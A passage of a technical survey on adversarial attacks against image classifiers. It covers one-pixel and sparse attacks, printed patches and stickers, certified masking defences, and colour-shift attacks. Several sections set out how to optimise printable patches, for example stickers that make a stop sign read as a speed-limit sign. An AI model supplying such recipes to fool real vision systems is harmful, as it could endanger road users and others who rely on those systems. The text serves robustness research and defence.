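Vargas and Su used propagation maps to show how a change to an image spreads through a ResNet. They ran the original and altered images through the network, subtracted one set of internal values from the other at each layer, and recorded the largest difference at each position. In one successful attack, the disturbance started as a dot and spread to strongly affect more than a quarter of the last layer's map.

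But failed attacks often looked the same. In two of them, the changed pixel's effect spread just as strongly, yet the network's confidence fell only from 99% to 52% in one and from 100% to 99% in the other. On average, the size of the disturbance did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, although the pixels changed in failed attacks tended to lie further from the centre of the image. The maps therefore show that a single pixel can influence the whole network, but not which pixels will change the answer.

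In a second experiment, Vargas and Su moved each successful one-pixel change to an adjacent pixel, keeping the colour change the same. It still worked 31.3% of the time on ResNet and 33.1% on LeNet, an older and simpler network, compared with 3.1% and 4.9% when they moved it to a random pixel. The weak spot is therefore usually a small area rather than one exact pixel, which fits the way filters share neighbouring values.

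Researchers can identify the vulnerable pixels exactly if the network is small enough. In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) analysed a handwritten-digit classifier with 92% accuracy, built from units that output either zero or their weighted sum. As long as the same units output zero, each class's score is a linear function of the pixels, so a constraint solver can determine whether any value of one pixel would give another class the highest score.

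For one image of a 3, Gopinath and colleagues found only one pixel out of 784 that could change the network's classification by itself. Turning it black changed the classification to 8. They then tested all 741 pairs of the 39 most influential pixels and found 93 pairs that changed the classification, 55 of which did not include that pixel. The true counts could be higher, because the solver excluded changes that would switch a unit on or off.

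The pairs suggest that one-pixel attacks are compatible with the accumulation account of adversarial examples, because an attacker can reach the same total with a few large terms or thousands of small ones. Su and colleagues argued instead that their results weaken this account, since changing one pixel leaves nothing to add up.

### What later one-pixel studies add

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies published since 2017. Most of the newer attacks replace differential evolution with faster searches, and one, RISOPA, runs up to 57 times faster. The review also describes an attack on a classifier that looks for dividing cells in 64×64 patches of breast tissue. Changing one pixel lowered the classifier's confidence in a positive finding from 0.96 to 0.10 in a reported 91% of cases, but making it mistake a negative patch for a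 positive one was harder.

The review shows that this evidence is narrow. Most of the studies tested convolutional networks from before 2020 on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits or similarly simple images. Only two released complete code. None measured how well vision transformers, which cut an image into square tiles before processing it, resist a one-pixel change. The studies also differ so much in data, networks and counting rules that Morshed and colleagues warn against ranking the attacks by success rate.

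The review needs careful reading because it gives the number of full texts retrieved as both 73 and 48. It also cites a paper on depth maps for stereoscopic images for its claim about physical attacks on traffic signs. According to its abstract, one pixel can "reliably" cause confident mistakes, but the evidence better fits its later discussion, which rates the practical threat as limited, partly because compression and resizing can erase the change.

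### Better searches with more pixels

Work on stronger attacks has mostly moved to allowing changes to tens of pixels. These attacks differ in how they handle the choice of which pixels to change, which has no gradient because each pixel is either selected or not.

SparseFool, from 2019, uses the L1 norm as a stand-in for the number of changed pixels. If the loss were linear, the best perturbation with a given L1 norm would change the value with the steepest slope until it reached 0 or 1, then the value with the next steepest slope, and so on. Most values would then stay unchanged, even without an explicit limit on how many could change.

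Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the L0 count with a smooth formula:

**L0(δ) ≈ Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)**

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. Because the formula is differentiable, gradient descent can lower the count. The attack first pushes the image across the decision boundary, then reduces the count until the image crosses back, then repeats both steps. The formula counts colour values, not pixels, so changing only a pixel's red value counts as one change.

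Other attacks fix the number of pixels, k, in advance. *SegPAR* (2026) traces these attacks from PGD₀, which adapts PGD to a pixel limit but easily gets stuck, to the newer sPGD. sPGD stores the colour changes and the choice of pixels separately. It gives every pixel an adjustable score and changes the k pixels with the highest scores. One version also keeps updating the colours for pixels outside the current set, so that suitable colours are available if those pixels' scores rise.

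Sparse-RS is a black-box attack. It swaps random pixels in and out, gives them random colours, and keeps a swap if it helps.

None of these attacks has been enough on its own to test a defence. The current standard, sparse-AutoAttack, runs two versions of sPGD along with Sparse-RS, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that, on models trained against sparse attacks, Sparse-RS left 35% to 61% of images unbroken, while a competing attack left 75% to 84%. Testing with only the weaker attack would have overstated robustness by at least 14 percentage points.

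The same paper proposes a single replacement method that uses gradients to suggest which pixels to add, with some randomness in case the gradients are misleading. It accepts a change only after checking the actual loss. The method relies more on measurements when choosing which pixels to drop, because the effect of a pixel already in the set is easier to judge than that of a new one.

An attacker can also limit how many groups of pixels they change, as Heshmati and colleagues (2025) do in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*. When a group forms one solid block, the attack is similar to a patch attack.

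### Between a few pixels and all of them

An L1 budget lets the attacker choose how widely to spread the change. On a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 4 is enough to turn one black pixel white, with a quarter of the budget left over, or to change about 127 colour values by 8/255 each.

Attacks with an L1 budget usually make large changes to a few pixel values, but they don't have to. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L1 budget fixed and also capped how much each value could change. They tested three attacks on six pairs of ordinary models and datasets. In each of the 18 cases, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success under some cap no higher than 32/255.

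On ImageNet, one attack fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 89.03% of correctly classified images without a cap on the change to each colour value, and on 84.99% with a cap of 4/255. For the same total change, the uncapped version altered the equivalent of about 215 of the image's 150,528 colour values, and the capped version about 1,770. So even the uncapped version needed far more than one pixel, though only about 0.14% of the values.

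The search has to take the cap into account. One attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 91.94% of the time when it did, but only 3.83% when Shirian and colleagues instead clipped the finished perturbations to 16/255.

By contrast, on two models trained to resist small changes to every pixel, the strongest L1 attack tested could not keep 95% of its success under any cap tried. This makes sense because these models already resist many small changes, which leaves attacks to rely on large ones. But a second attack did tolerate caps on the same models, so the pattern depends partly on the search method.

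Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, varied the norm from L1 to L2 on nine networks and four datasets. They adjusted each perturbation budget until accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. The perturbations were most concentrated near p = 1.3, although the theory for a linear loss suggests p = 1. Part of this difference is an artefact, because the experiment used one algorithm at p = 1 and another for all other values.

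The result for defended models is clearer. After adversarial training with a mix of these norms, attacks near L1 had to change almost every pixel to do the same damage. This count includes even tiny changes, so the changes may not all be visible.

### Defences against few-pixel changes

A median filter easily removes an isolated odd pixel by replacing each pixel's value with the middle value in its neighbourhood. In a 3×3 window, one altered value can move the median only to the next value in the sorted list, however extreme the new colour is. An attacker needs to control five of the nine values to set the result freely. The filter also blurs fine detail, which matters in a 32×32 image.

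A defender can also flag images for which the model's answer changes after smoothing. Su and colleagues did not expect their attack to evade such checks better than other sparse attacks do. A newer detector, *USAD* (2026), detected sPGD attacks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels with a power of 1.000 in nearly all settings, at a controlled rate of false alarms. These results are encouraging but call for caution, because Carlini and Wagner got past ten earlier detectors in 2017 by designing attacks to evade them.

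Randomised ablation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2019, provides a guarantee instead. The defender gives the classifier only a small random selection of pixels and records its answer. The defender repeats this many times with new selections and uses the most common answer.

An altered pixel can affect a vote only if it is in the selection. If the image has d pixels, the defender shows k of them, and the attacker changes r, the chance that a selection includes at least one altered pixel is:

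**Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)**

C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. The attacker can change at most a share Δ of the votes, whatever colours they use. If the winning class has more than ½ + Δ of the votes, it keeps a majority, so the answer can't change.

Suppose the defender shows 75 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels. For one altered pixel, Δ is 7.3%, so a class with more than 57.3% of the votes is safe. For five pixels, Δ is 31.7% and the class needs more than 81.7%. For ten pixels, Δ exceeds 50%, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee. Showing fewer pixels would extend the guarantee to more altered pixels but make each vote less accurate. In practice the defender estimates the vote shares from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%.

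Levine and Feizi certified more than half of their handwritten-digit images against any changes to as many as 8 pixels. On ImageNet, the median guarantee covered 16 pixels, about 0.03% of a 224×224 image.

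## How does a printed patch override the rest of the image?

If the changed pixels form one solid block, an attacker can print the block and put it in front of the camera instead of editing the image file. But the attacker then can't know in advance what else the image will contain, or the block's position, size, tilt and lighting. According to *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), ordinary adversarial noise stops working when the camera angle, rotation or lighting changes.

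### One pattern for any scene

Brown and colleagues made these unknowns part of the search. Their attacker looks for the patch p that solves:

**maximise over p: E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]**

Here ŷ is the target class, such as "toaster". The operator A rotates and scales the patch according to the transformation t, then pastes it onto image x at location l. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations.

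Researchers call this averaging expectation over transformation (EOT). Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced it in 2017, in work that included 3D-printed objects. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the attacker samples it:

1. Pick a random photograph, position, angle and size.
2. Paste the patch in accordingly.
3. Compute how the log-probability of "toaster" responds to each colour value in the patch.
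4. Move the patch's colours a small step in the direction that raises it.
5. Go back to step 1 with a new random draw.

Over many rounds, the patch accumulates details that help on most photographs, while those that help on some and hurt on others tend to cancel out. The logarithm gives extra weight to hard cases, because raising the probability of "toaster" from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1.

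*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual modern version, which also varies brightness, contrast and noise. There is no particular reason to expect the patch to work under conditions outside the range sampled in training. Brown and colleagues advise readers who print their sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

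Brown and colleagues trained one patch on five ImageNet classifiers at once and averaged its success over all five. For a black-box test, they trained on four and attacked the fifth. Each measurement used 400 test images with the patch in random positions. Larger patches worked better. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) reports that, with white-box access, the patch had to cover roughly 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. That is a square about 71 pixels wide in a 224×224 image. A disguised patch, made to resemble a tie-dye peace sign, had to cover about 35%. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, did much worse than the optimised patches.

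In the printed demonstration, VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it classified the photograph as "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box attack because VGG16 was one of the five models used in training. The sticker also had some effect on a phone app that Brown and colleagues had not trained against, but only when the sticker filled a large part of the picture.

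### Smaller patches, eyeglasses and stop signs

Karmon and colleagues wanted to know how small a patch could be if it was applied digitally rather than printed. They used a 42×42 square on 299×299 images, about 2% of the pixels, and placed it near a corner to avoid the main object. They searched for a patch that raised the target class's raw score and lowered the score of whichever class currently ranked highest.

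Some of the highest success rates in these experiments come from patches with colour values outside the valid range, which no printer or screen can produce. One such patch, fitted to one image and one position, made the target class the top answer in 91% of trials, but moving it by a single pixel brought back the original answer.

Training over 100 images and random positions fixed this. With valid colours, the resulting patches made the target class the top answer in 74.1% of attempts on new images. Karmon and colleagues attacked only one network, Inception-v3, always put the patch in the bottom right corner for this test, and did not rotate or resize it. Their result therefore doesn't show that Brown and colleagues' patches were five times larger than necessary.

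A patch's success depended heavily on its target class. "Baseball" patches worked on more than 90% of images from most of the classes tested, while "volcano" patches mostly worked on fewer than 20%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can more easily imitate a class with a distinctive local texture than one defined by its overall shape.

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Mahmood Sharif and colleagues had already fooled face recognition with a pattern printed on eyeglass frames. Glasses always sit in the same place on the face, which removes much of the uncertainty about where the pattern will appear. Brown and colleagues note that the frames could make the wearer pass for any chosen person, but that each pair was made for one wearer's face and a fixed orientation. The tests also involved little variation in pose, distance or lighting.

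A road sign is harder, because an approaching car sees it from constantly changing distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers for one known object, a stop sign. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), solves:

**minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(x + T(M·δ)), y\*) ]**

J is the loss for the target class y\*, and λ sets the penalty on the size of the change. The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. T bends and scales the stickers to match the sign in each picture, and NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The average runs over real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, along with synthetic crops and brightness changes. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs because they expected synthetic changes alone to miss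 some physical effects.

To choose the mask, they first let the attack change the whole sign under an L1 penalty to find where changes have the most effect. They then placed a mask over those regions, shaped it to look like graffiti, and ran the optimisation again with an L2 penalty.

The resulting black and white stickers made a classifier label a real stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of laboratory photographs and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Against a second classifier, the figures were 80% and 87.5%. Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers, which worked on pictures already cropped to the sign. A car also has to find the sign, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites several studies in which stickers like these did not fool detectors.

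### What can a printer reproduce?

A search over pixel values will happily pick colours that no ink can produce. Sharif and colleagues addressed this with the non-printability score, the NPS term in the formula above:

**NPS = Σ over colours c in the patch of [ Π over printable colours q of |c − q| ]**

Suppose a printer can produce only two greys, 0.2 and 0.8. The penalty for a patch colour is the product of its distances from these greys, so a colour of 0.2 scores 0 × 0.6 = 0 and a colour of 0.5 scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The penalty is zero whenever a colour matches any printable one. But with 30 printable colours, each at a distance of 0.5 from the patch colour, the product is about one billionth, so a long palette can make the penalty almost vanish unless the attacker gives it a very large weight.

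Sharif and colleagues also penalised total variation, which adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. This discourages fine speckle, which printers and cameras reproduce badly.

Distance causes a similar problem, because a fine black and white checkerboard looks plain grey from far enough away and loses its effect on the model. Bagley and colleagues therefore build their patches out of larger areas of uniform colour. At every training step, an algorithm groups pixels that are close in both position and colour, and paints each group with its average colour. The search then adjusts the groups' colours and boundaries together, whereas earlier attacks fixed the boundaries before training. The new patches outperformed earlier designs in tests with a person detector, life-sized cardboard figures and a screen to display the patches.

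Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found that the reproduced colours were on average 46% less vivid than the requested ones. They then optimised roof decals meant to hide vehicles from models that analyse drone images. One set of decals could use only the measured colours and another used an idealised palette, with all other settings the same.

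Real ink strengthened the attack on several models. Against DeepLabv3, which labels every pixel of an image, average success rose from 65.5% to 77.5%. Against CLIPSeg, which outlines whatever a text prompt names, it fell from 55.3% to 43.4% for the prompt "a car". Neither vividness nor the number of inks explained the difference. When Shrestha and colleagues kept both roughly the same and picked the hues at random, success against a third model ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%. Some sets of colours evidently work much better than others, but nobody has explained why.

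Printing constraints can still make a patch much less effective when combined. Limits on fine detail, smoothness and colours, together with a requirement to resemble an ordinary cargo decal, cut one 1.2-metre patch's success rate from 4.2% to 0.1%.

All these figures come from simulated scenes. Shrestha and colleagues also put printed decals on die-cast model vehicles, and none of them worked. But the test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate that the simulation had predicted, since the result is compatible with a true rate as high as 13.3%.

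Their study also shows why a patch experiment needs a control. YOLOv8n, a common object detector, missed 6.3% of vehicles carrying one of the optimised decals, but it also missed 3.7% of vehicles carrying an ordinary decal of the same size, because any decal on a roof hides part of the vehicle.

*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) uses plain black or white stickers in the same location on every street sign, so an attacker does not have to compute a new pattern for each sign and may not need a colour printer.

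### Why can a small region outweigh the object?

The linear cat-or-dog classifier from the earlier sections, with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 on each colour value, partly explains this. A 10×10 patch covers about 10% of a CIFAR-10 image and contains 300 colour values. If half of them have positive weights, the attacker can set those to 1 and the rest to 0, which adds 150 × 0.01 = 1.5 to the score, whatever the photograph shows. Changing every value in the image by 8/255, each in the direction that raises the score, adds about 0.96. The patch has a larger effect despite covering much less of the image because it can use the full range of colours.

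In this toy classifier, the patch would fail if it moved, because each weight applies to only one pixel. Image networks apply the same filters across the whole picture, so a pattern that triggers a filter in one corner can also trigger it in another.

Many convolutional networks average their final features over a grid of positions, 7×7 in ResNet-50. Suppose a banana adds 10 points to the "banana" score at 20 of the 49 positions, for an average of about 4.1. A patch that adds 60 points to the "toaster" score at 5 positions produces an average of about 6.1, so the network classifies the image as a toaster. Ordinary objects rarely produce values that extreme, but a standard network doesn't cap them.

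Brown and colleagues argue that the patch overrides the rest of the image because it is far more salient to the network than any real object. In their explanation, a network has to learn to pick out the most salient item because ImageNet photographs often show several things but have only one correct label.

Karmon and colleagues doubted that a patch works by capturing all of the network's attention, and tested the idea by repairing patched images. They followed the gradient to change pixels anywhere in the picture until the network gave the right answer again, and recorded where the changes fell. If the idea were right, most changes should have fallen inside the patch. In the examples they show, many fell outside, and in some the repair left the patch mostly unchanged.

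A gradient can mislead as evidence of what caused an error, because it shows where a small change to the image would help correct the error, which may not be where the error came from. If the patch has pushed some of the model's internal values to an extreme, small changes inside the patch may barely affect the output, even though the patch caused the mistake.

In Shrestha and colleagues' heat maps of the evidence for "vehicle", the evidence under the decal mostly just weakened, and at most 6% of what remained lay inside the decal's outline. These maps also don't show attention moving to the decal. But the decals were designed to stop a model from detecting a vehicle, which is a different task from making it detect a toaster.

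In their other experiment, they fitted printable patches to 24 individual frames, one patch per frame, and the model's output lost on average 26.2% of the vehicle pixels outside the patch. A single patch that had to work on every vehicle removed only 3.0% of them. So a patch can disrupt the model's output well beyond its own edges, but this effect is much smaller when the attacker needs one pattern for all scenes.

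**Convolutional networks and transformers.** A vision transformer lets each image tile draw on information from other tiles, often from the first layer, while a convolutional network spreads information outwards through small filters. It would be reasonable to expect patches to work better on transformers, but Shrestha and colleagues' results don't show this. They optimised their decals partly on a small transformer, SegFormer-B0, and then tried them on five other models of the same kind:

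| Model | Type | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | Convolutional | 77.5% |
| FCN | Convolutional | 21.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 (attacked directly) | Transformer | 14.7% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 6.0% |
| Swin | Transformer | 3.5% |
| SegFormer-B2 | Transformer | 1.7% |

The two weakest models are convolutional, but they are also the oldest designs. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, performs similarly to Swin, and both use the same type of decoder. The type of network therefore seems to matter less than the particular model, at least for patches that transfer. Transformers have a clearer advantage when a defender covers parts of the image.

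### Hiding a patch without knowing where it is

Before 2021, most certified defences against patches limited each internal feature to a small window of the image, so that a patch could corrupt only a few features. This also prevented any feature from covering a whole object, which reduced accuracy. PatchGuard, the best of these defences on ImageNet, classified about 55% of clean images correctly.

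*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead covers parts of the image with blank masks and leaves the classifier unchanged. The set of masks must include at least one that fully hides the patch, wherever it is.

Take a picture that is a single row of six pixels and a patch two pixels wide. Three masks, each three pixels wide, are enough. Suppose the picture shows a dog, and the attacker puts a patch on pixels 3 and 4 that makes the classifier answer "cat":

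| Mask | Pixels hidden | Patch fully hidden? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | No | cat |
| B | 3–5 | Yes | dog |
| C | 4–6 | No | cat |

A majority vote would return "cat". PatchCleanser instead runs a second test on every mask whose prediction differs from the majority, which here is only B. It leaves B in place and adds each of the masks in turn. B already hides the patch, so the prediction is "dog" every time, and the algorithm returns "dog".

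If the patch is instead at pixels 4 and 5, both B and C hide it. "Dog" has the majority, but A gives "cat". Adding B to A hides the patch and changes the answer to "dog", so the algorithm discards "cat" and returns the majority answer.

To certify an image, the defender takes a clean, labelled version and applies every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. If the classifier gives the right label every time, no permitted patch can change the defence's answer on that image. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, some mask hides it and the classifier gives the right label, so the first-round predictions can't all agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority label always fails the second round, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the right label. The right label always passes, because once a mask hides the patch, adding a second mask doesn't change the prediction.

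Xiang and colleagues normally use 36 masks in a 6×6 grid, which gives 666 pairs. To ensure that at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it is, each mask must be at least as wide as the patch plus the step between masks, minus one pixel. For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, the step is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide, so it covers four times the patch's area.

For a patch covering about 2% of the image, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet test images using a vision transformer and 53.0% using a ResNet. The transformer's accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below its accuracy without the defence.

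The guarantee assumes one square patch, no larger than a size the defender chose in advance. A larger patch may stick out from under every mask, and then the proof no longer applies. The defender can plan for larger patches, but certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a 64×64 patch and 20.5% for a 112×112 one. On a sample of 500 images, PatchCleanser certified 68.2% against one square covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% against any rectangle of up to that area and 45.8% against two such squares.

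### Certified defences since 2025

PatchCleanser needs a classifier that still works when large masks cover parts of the image, which is difficult for some tasks. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to normally trained traffic-sign classifiers and could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of images. One mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign can hide the digits, and with one of the two networks, none of the 651 speed-limit images could be certified. When they trained the classifiers on images covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, certified accuracy rose to between 53.5% and 60.0%.

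In a test with an actual patch attack, adding PatchCleanser to the normally trained ResNet-50 slightly lowered its accuracy on patched signs, from 76.6% to 74.6%. With the new training, the defended network classified 85.7% correctly. The attack targeted the undefended network, so a patch designed to beat the whole defence might lower that figure, but not below the certified 60.0%.

PatchCleanser certificates are also limited to clean test images whose labels the defender already knows, so users can't rely on them to check whether a new picture is safe. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that replacing the true label with the model's own answer doesn't solve this. If a patch has changed the answer from "dog" to "cat", the model will still answer "dog" when a mask hides the patch, so the masked answers can never all be "cat".

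MRCert looks for one mask after which no three further masks change the answer. If it finds one, it can certify the answer even though the picture already contains a patch. It did so, with the correct label, for 35.1% of the ImageNet pictures in which a 16×16 patch had fooled the undefended classifier, and for 24.8% with a 32×32 patch. The extra masks reduce the number of clean images it can certify, as these ImageNet results for 32×32 patches show:

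| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard (2021) | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a ResNet (2021) | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer (2021) | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE, a faster masking defence (2024) | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert (2026) | 81.3% | 39.5% |

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the double-masking method to classifiers that give one picture several labels.

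In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure of 75.5% for the same patch size, with only one round of masking. Their masks overlap so that exactly six of them hide each possible patch. If the model's answers on the masked images disagree and one class has exactly six votes, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

Their theorems show that the masks cover every patch position often enough, but not that the vote gives the right label. Suppose the six masks that hide a patch all give "dog", as does a seventh that hides most of it, and all the other masks give "cat". No class then has exactly six votes, so the defence wrongly returns "cat".

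The 75.5% is also suspiciously close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports, an older masking defence. Minority Reports guarantees only that it will detect an attack, which is much easier than recovering the right answer. A single round of masking doesn't necessarily take less computation, either. CertMask's formula gives 1,176 masked copies of each image in this setting, while PatchCleanser needs at most 666.

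## Can a change of colour, angle or style fool a classifier?

Masking defences work because a patch covers only part of the image. A change of colour or angle affects the whole image, so no mask can hide it. Such a change is also usually far too large for a norm budget, so the attacker is instead limited to changes that leave the content recognisable.

### Turning the colour wheel

Hue, saturation and value (HSV) are an alternative to red, green and blue (RGB) amounts for describing a colour. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation runs from 0 for grey to 1 for the most vivid version of the hue. Value is the largest of the three RGB amounts.

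A pixel with RGB values (200, 100, 50) is orange-brown. In HSV, its value is 200, its saturation is (200 − 50)/200 = 0.75, and its hue is 60° × (100 − 50)/(200 − 50) = 20°. Rotating the hue by 180° while keeping saturation and value fixed gives (50, 150, 200), a sky blue. The red and blue channels each change by 150/255, nearly 19 times an 8/255 budget.

Hosseini and Poovendran built their attack on the finding that people name objects by shape more than by colour. For each image, it works like this:

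1. Pick a random turn of the hue, anywhere on the wheel.
2. Pick a random saturation shift between −i/1,000 and +i/1,000, where i is the number of trials so far.
3. Apply both shifts to every pixel, leave the value alone, and submit the picture.
4. Stop if the model's answer changes. Otherwise start again, for up to 1,000 trials.

The first trial changes only the hue, and later trials allow increasingly large shifts in saturation. On CIFAR-10, the search cut the accuracy of a VGG16 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. After a single random hue change, the network misclassified more than 14% of the images, though that figure may include some of the 6.4% it got wrong without any change.

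Adjusting two numbers is enough to make a classifier give some wrong answer, but usually not one the attacker chose. Targeted attacks succeeded 35.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) tried the same method on ImageNet in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, and it reached the target class in 1.2% of attempts.

HSV also matches human perception only roughly. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same HSV value, but a standard greyscale conversion turns yellow into a light grey of 226 and blue into a dark grey of 29, on a 0–255 scale. Raising the saturation everywhere tints white walls and grey roads.

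### More freedom, different limits

Later colour attacks gave the attacker more choice of colours and added other limits to keep the picture natural.

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduces ReColorAdv, an attack that recolours an image with a single function, so pixels that start with the same colour must end with the same colour. ReColorAdv sets the function's output at a grid of points in colour space and interpolates between them. It limits how far any colour can move and penalises treating similar colours differently, so if green pixels get lighter, yellow-green ones should too. The attacker can then use PGD to search for the function.

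The RGB version of ReColorAdv could shift each colour channel by up to about 25/255. Another version used CIELUV, a colour space in which equal distances correspond to roughly equal differences in perceived colour. On CIFAR-10, the attack cut a ResNet-32's accuracy from 92.2% to 5.9% in RGB and to 3.0% in CIELUV.

The single function restricts the attacker less than it seems to. The CIELUV grid has 16 × 32 × 32 points with three numbers each, or 49,152 in total, sixteen times the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. If every pixel has a different colour, only the cap and the smoothness penalty stop the attack from recolouring each pixel independently.

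*ColorFool*, by Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), uses a segmentation network to divide the picture into regions such as sky, grass and wall. It leaves people unchanged, keeps vegetation between green and yellow, and keeps sky and water between green and blue. Everything else can take any colour. The attack tries random colour shifts within these limits, makes them larger as the trials go on, and never changes the lightness.

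On ImageNet, ColorFool changed a ResNet-50's prediction for 91.7% of images. Without the protected regions the rate was 94.8%, so protecting them lowered the attack's success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack, cAdv, removes the colour from a picture, leaving only its lightness, and has a neural network colour it in again. The network accepts hints, small samples of colour at chosen places. The attacker uses gradients to adjust the hints and their positions until the classifier gives the target answer.

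To keep the result plausible, cAdv measures the network's confidence in the colour of each area. It takes its starting hints from areas where confidence is high, such as roads, which are nearly always grey, and this keeps those areas close to their true colours. It can change the colour of an umbrella more freely, because an umbrella could be any colour. On images from ten ImageNet classes, cAdv made a ResNet-50 predict the target class in 99.8% of attempts.

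Bhattad and colleagues also let the attack change the recolouring network itself, with no hints. The colours became unrealistic, but they suggest what the classifier had learned. To make the classifier label a car as a tench (a fish), the attack coloured the grey road blue. Pictures altered to be classified as "golf cart" took on a green tint, like the grass in most golf-cart photographs.

**A library of real colours.** Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, collected 20 colour distributions from real photographs for each of 150 kinds of region. The attack picks a distribution for each region in the picture and mixes them in proportion to area. It then shifts the picture's colours towards that mixture:

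**x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H**

Here μ is the picture's average colour, μ_H is the mixture's average colour, and T is a 3×3 matrix that stretches and rotates the spread of colours. The attack tries 50 random mixtures on a surrogate model, keeps the most damaging one, and fine-tunes T using gradients. It does this ten times and keeps the best result.

The same T applies to every pixel, so the library controls the overall mix of colours but not which region gets which colour. The formula doesn't guarantee that the sky gets a realistic sky colour.

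### Do colour changes transfer?

Yuan and colleagues computed each attack on a ResNet-18 and then showed the images to other models, including VGG-19 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The table gives their error rates:

| Attack | Main limit on the colours | VGG-19 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 11.4% | 5.8% |
| Hue and saturation | Same two shifts for every pixel | 46.9% | 22.2% |
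| ReColorAdv | One smooth, capped function | 39.9% | 17.3% |
| cAdv | Output of a recolouring network | 40.8% | 30.4% |
| ColorFool | Natural ranges for some regions | 27.8% | 9.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour mixtures from real photographs | 72.1% | 32.8% |

Yuan and colleagues counted a model's existing mistakes as successful attacks, so the ordinary error rates in the first row are the baseline for the other rows. ColorFool's 9.2% success rate on DeiT-S is only 3.4 points above that baseline.

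The ranking also partly reflects how much colour change each attack permits. In a separate test that used Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Natural Color Fool raised VGG-19's error rate to 57.7%. Without its colour library, the attack could make only small adjustments to the picture's own colours, and the error rate was 18.6%.

Researchers disagree about whether colour attacks transfer better than pixel attacks. Shamsabadi and colleagues found success rates on unseen models of up to 77% for colour attacks and no more than 41% for pixel attacks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* that colour attacks still transfer less well. Much of the disagreement probably comes from which pixel attacks were used for comparison, since most of those that Shamsabadi and colleagues tested were not designed to transfer. Their 77% figure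 was also against AlexNet, which classified only 51.7% of the clean images correctly.

### Would greyscale solve it?

Removing the colour from every picture does not protect a classifier from an attacker who can also change lightness. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network on greyscale images, and the ReColorAdv attack cut its accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1%.

Greyscale works better against transferred attacks. In Yuan and colleagues' test with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Natural Color Fool raised VGG-19's error rate by about 46 percentage points on colour pictures, but by only 11 (from 26.7% to 37.9%) on pictures first converted to greyscale. However, greyscale alone more than doubled the network's errors on ordinary pictures.

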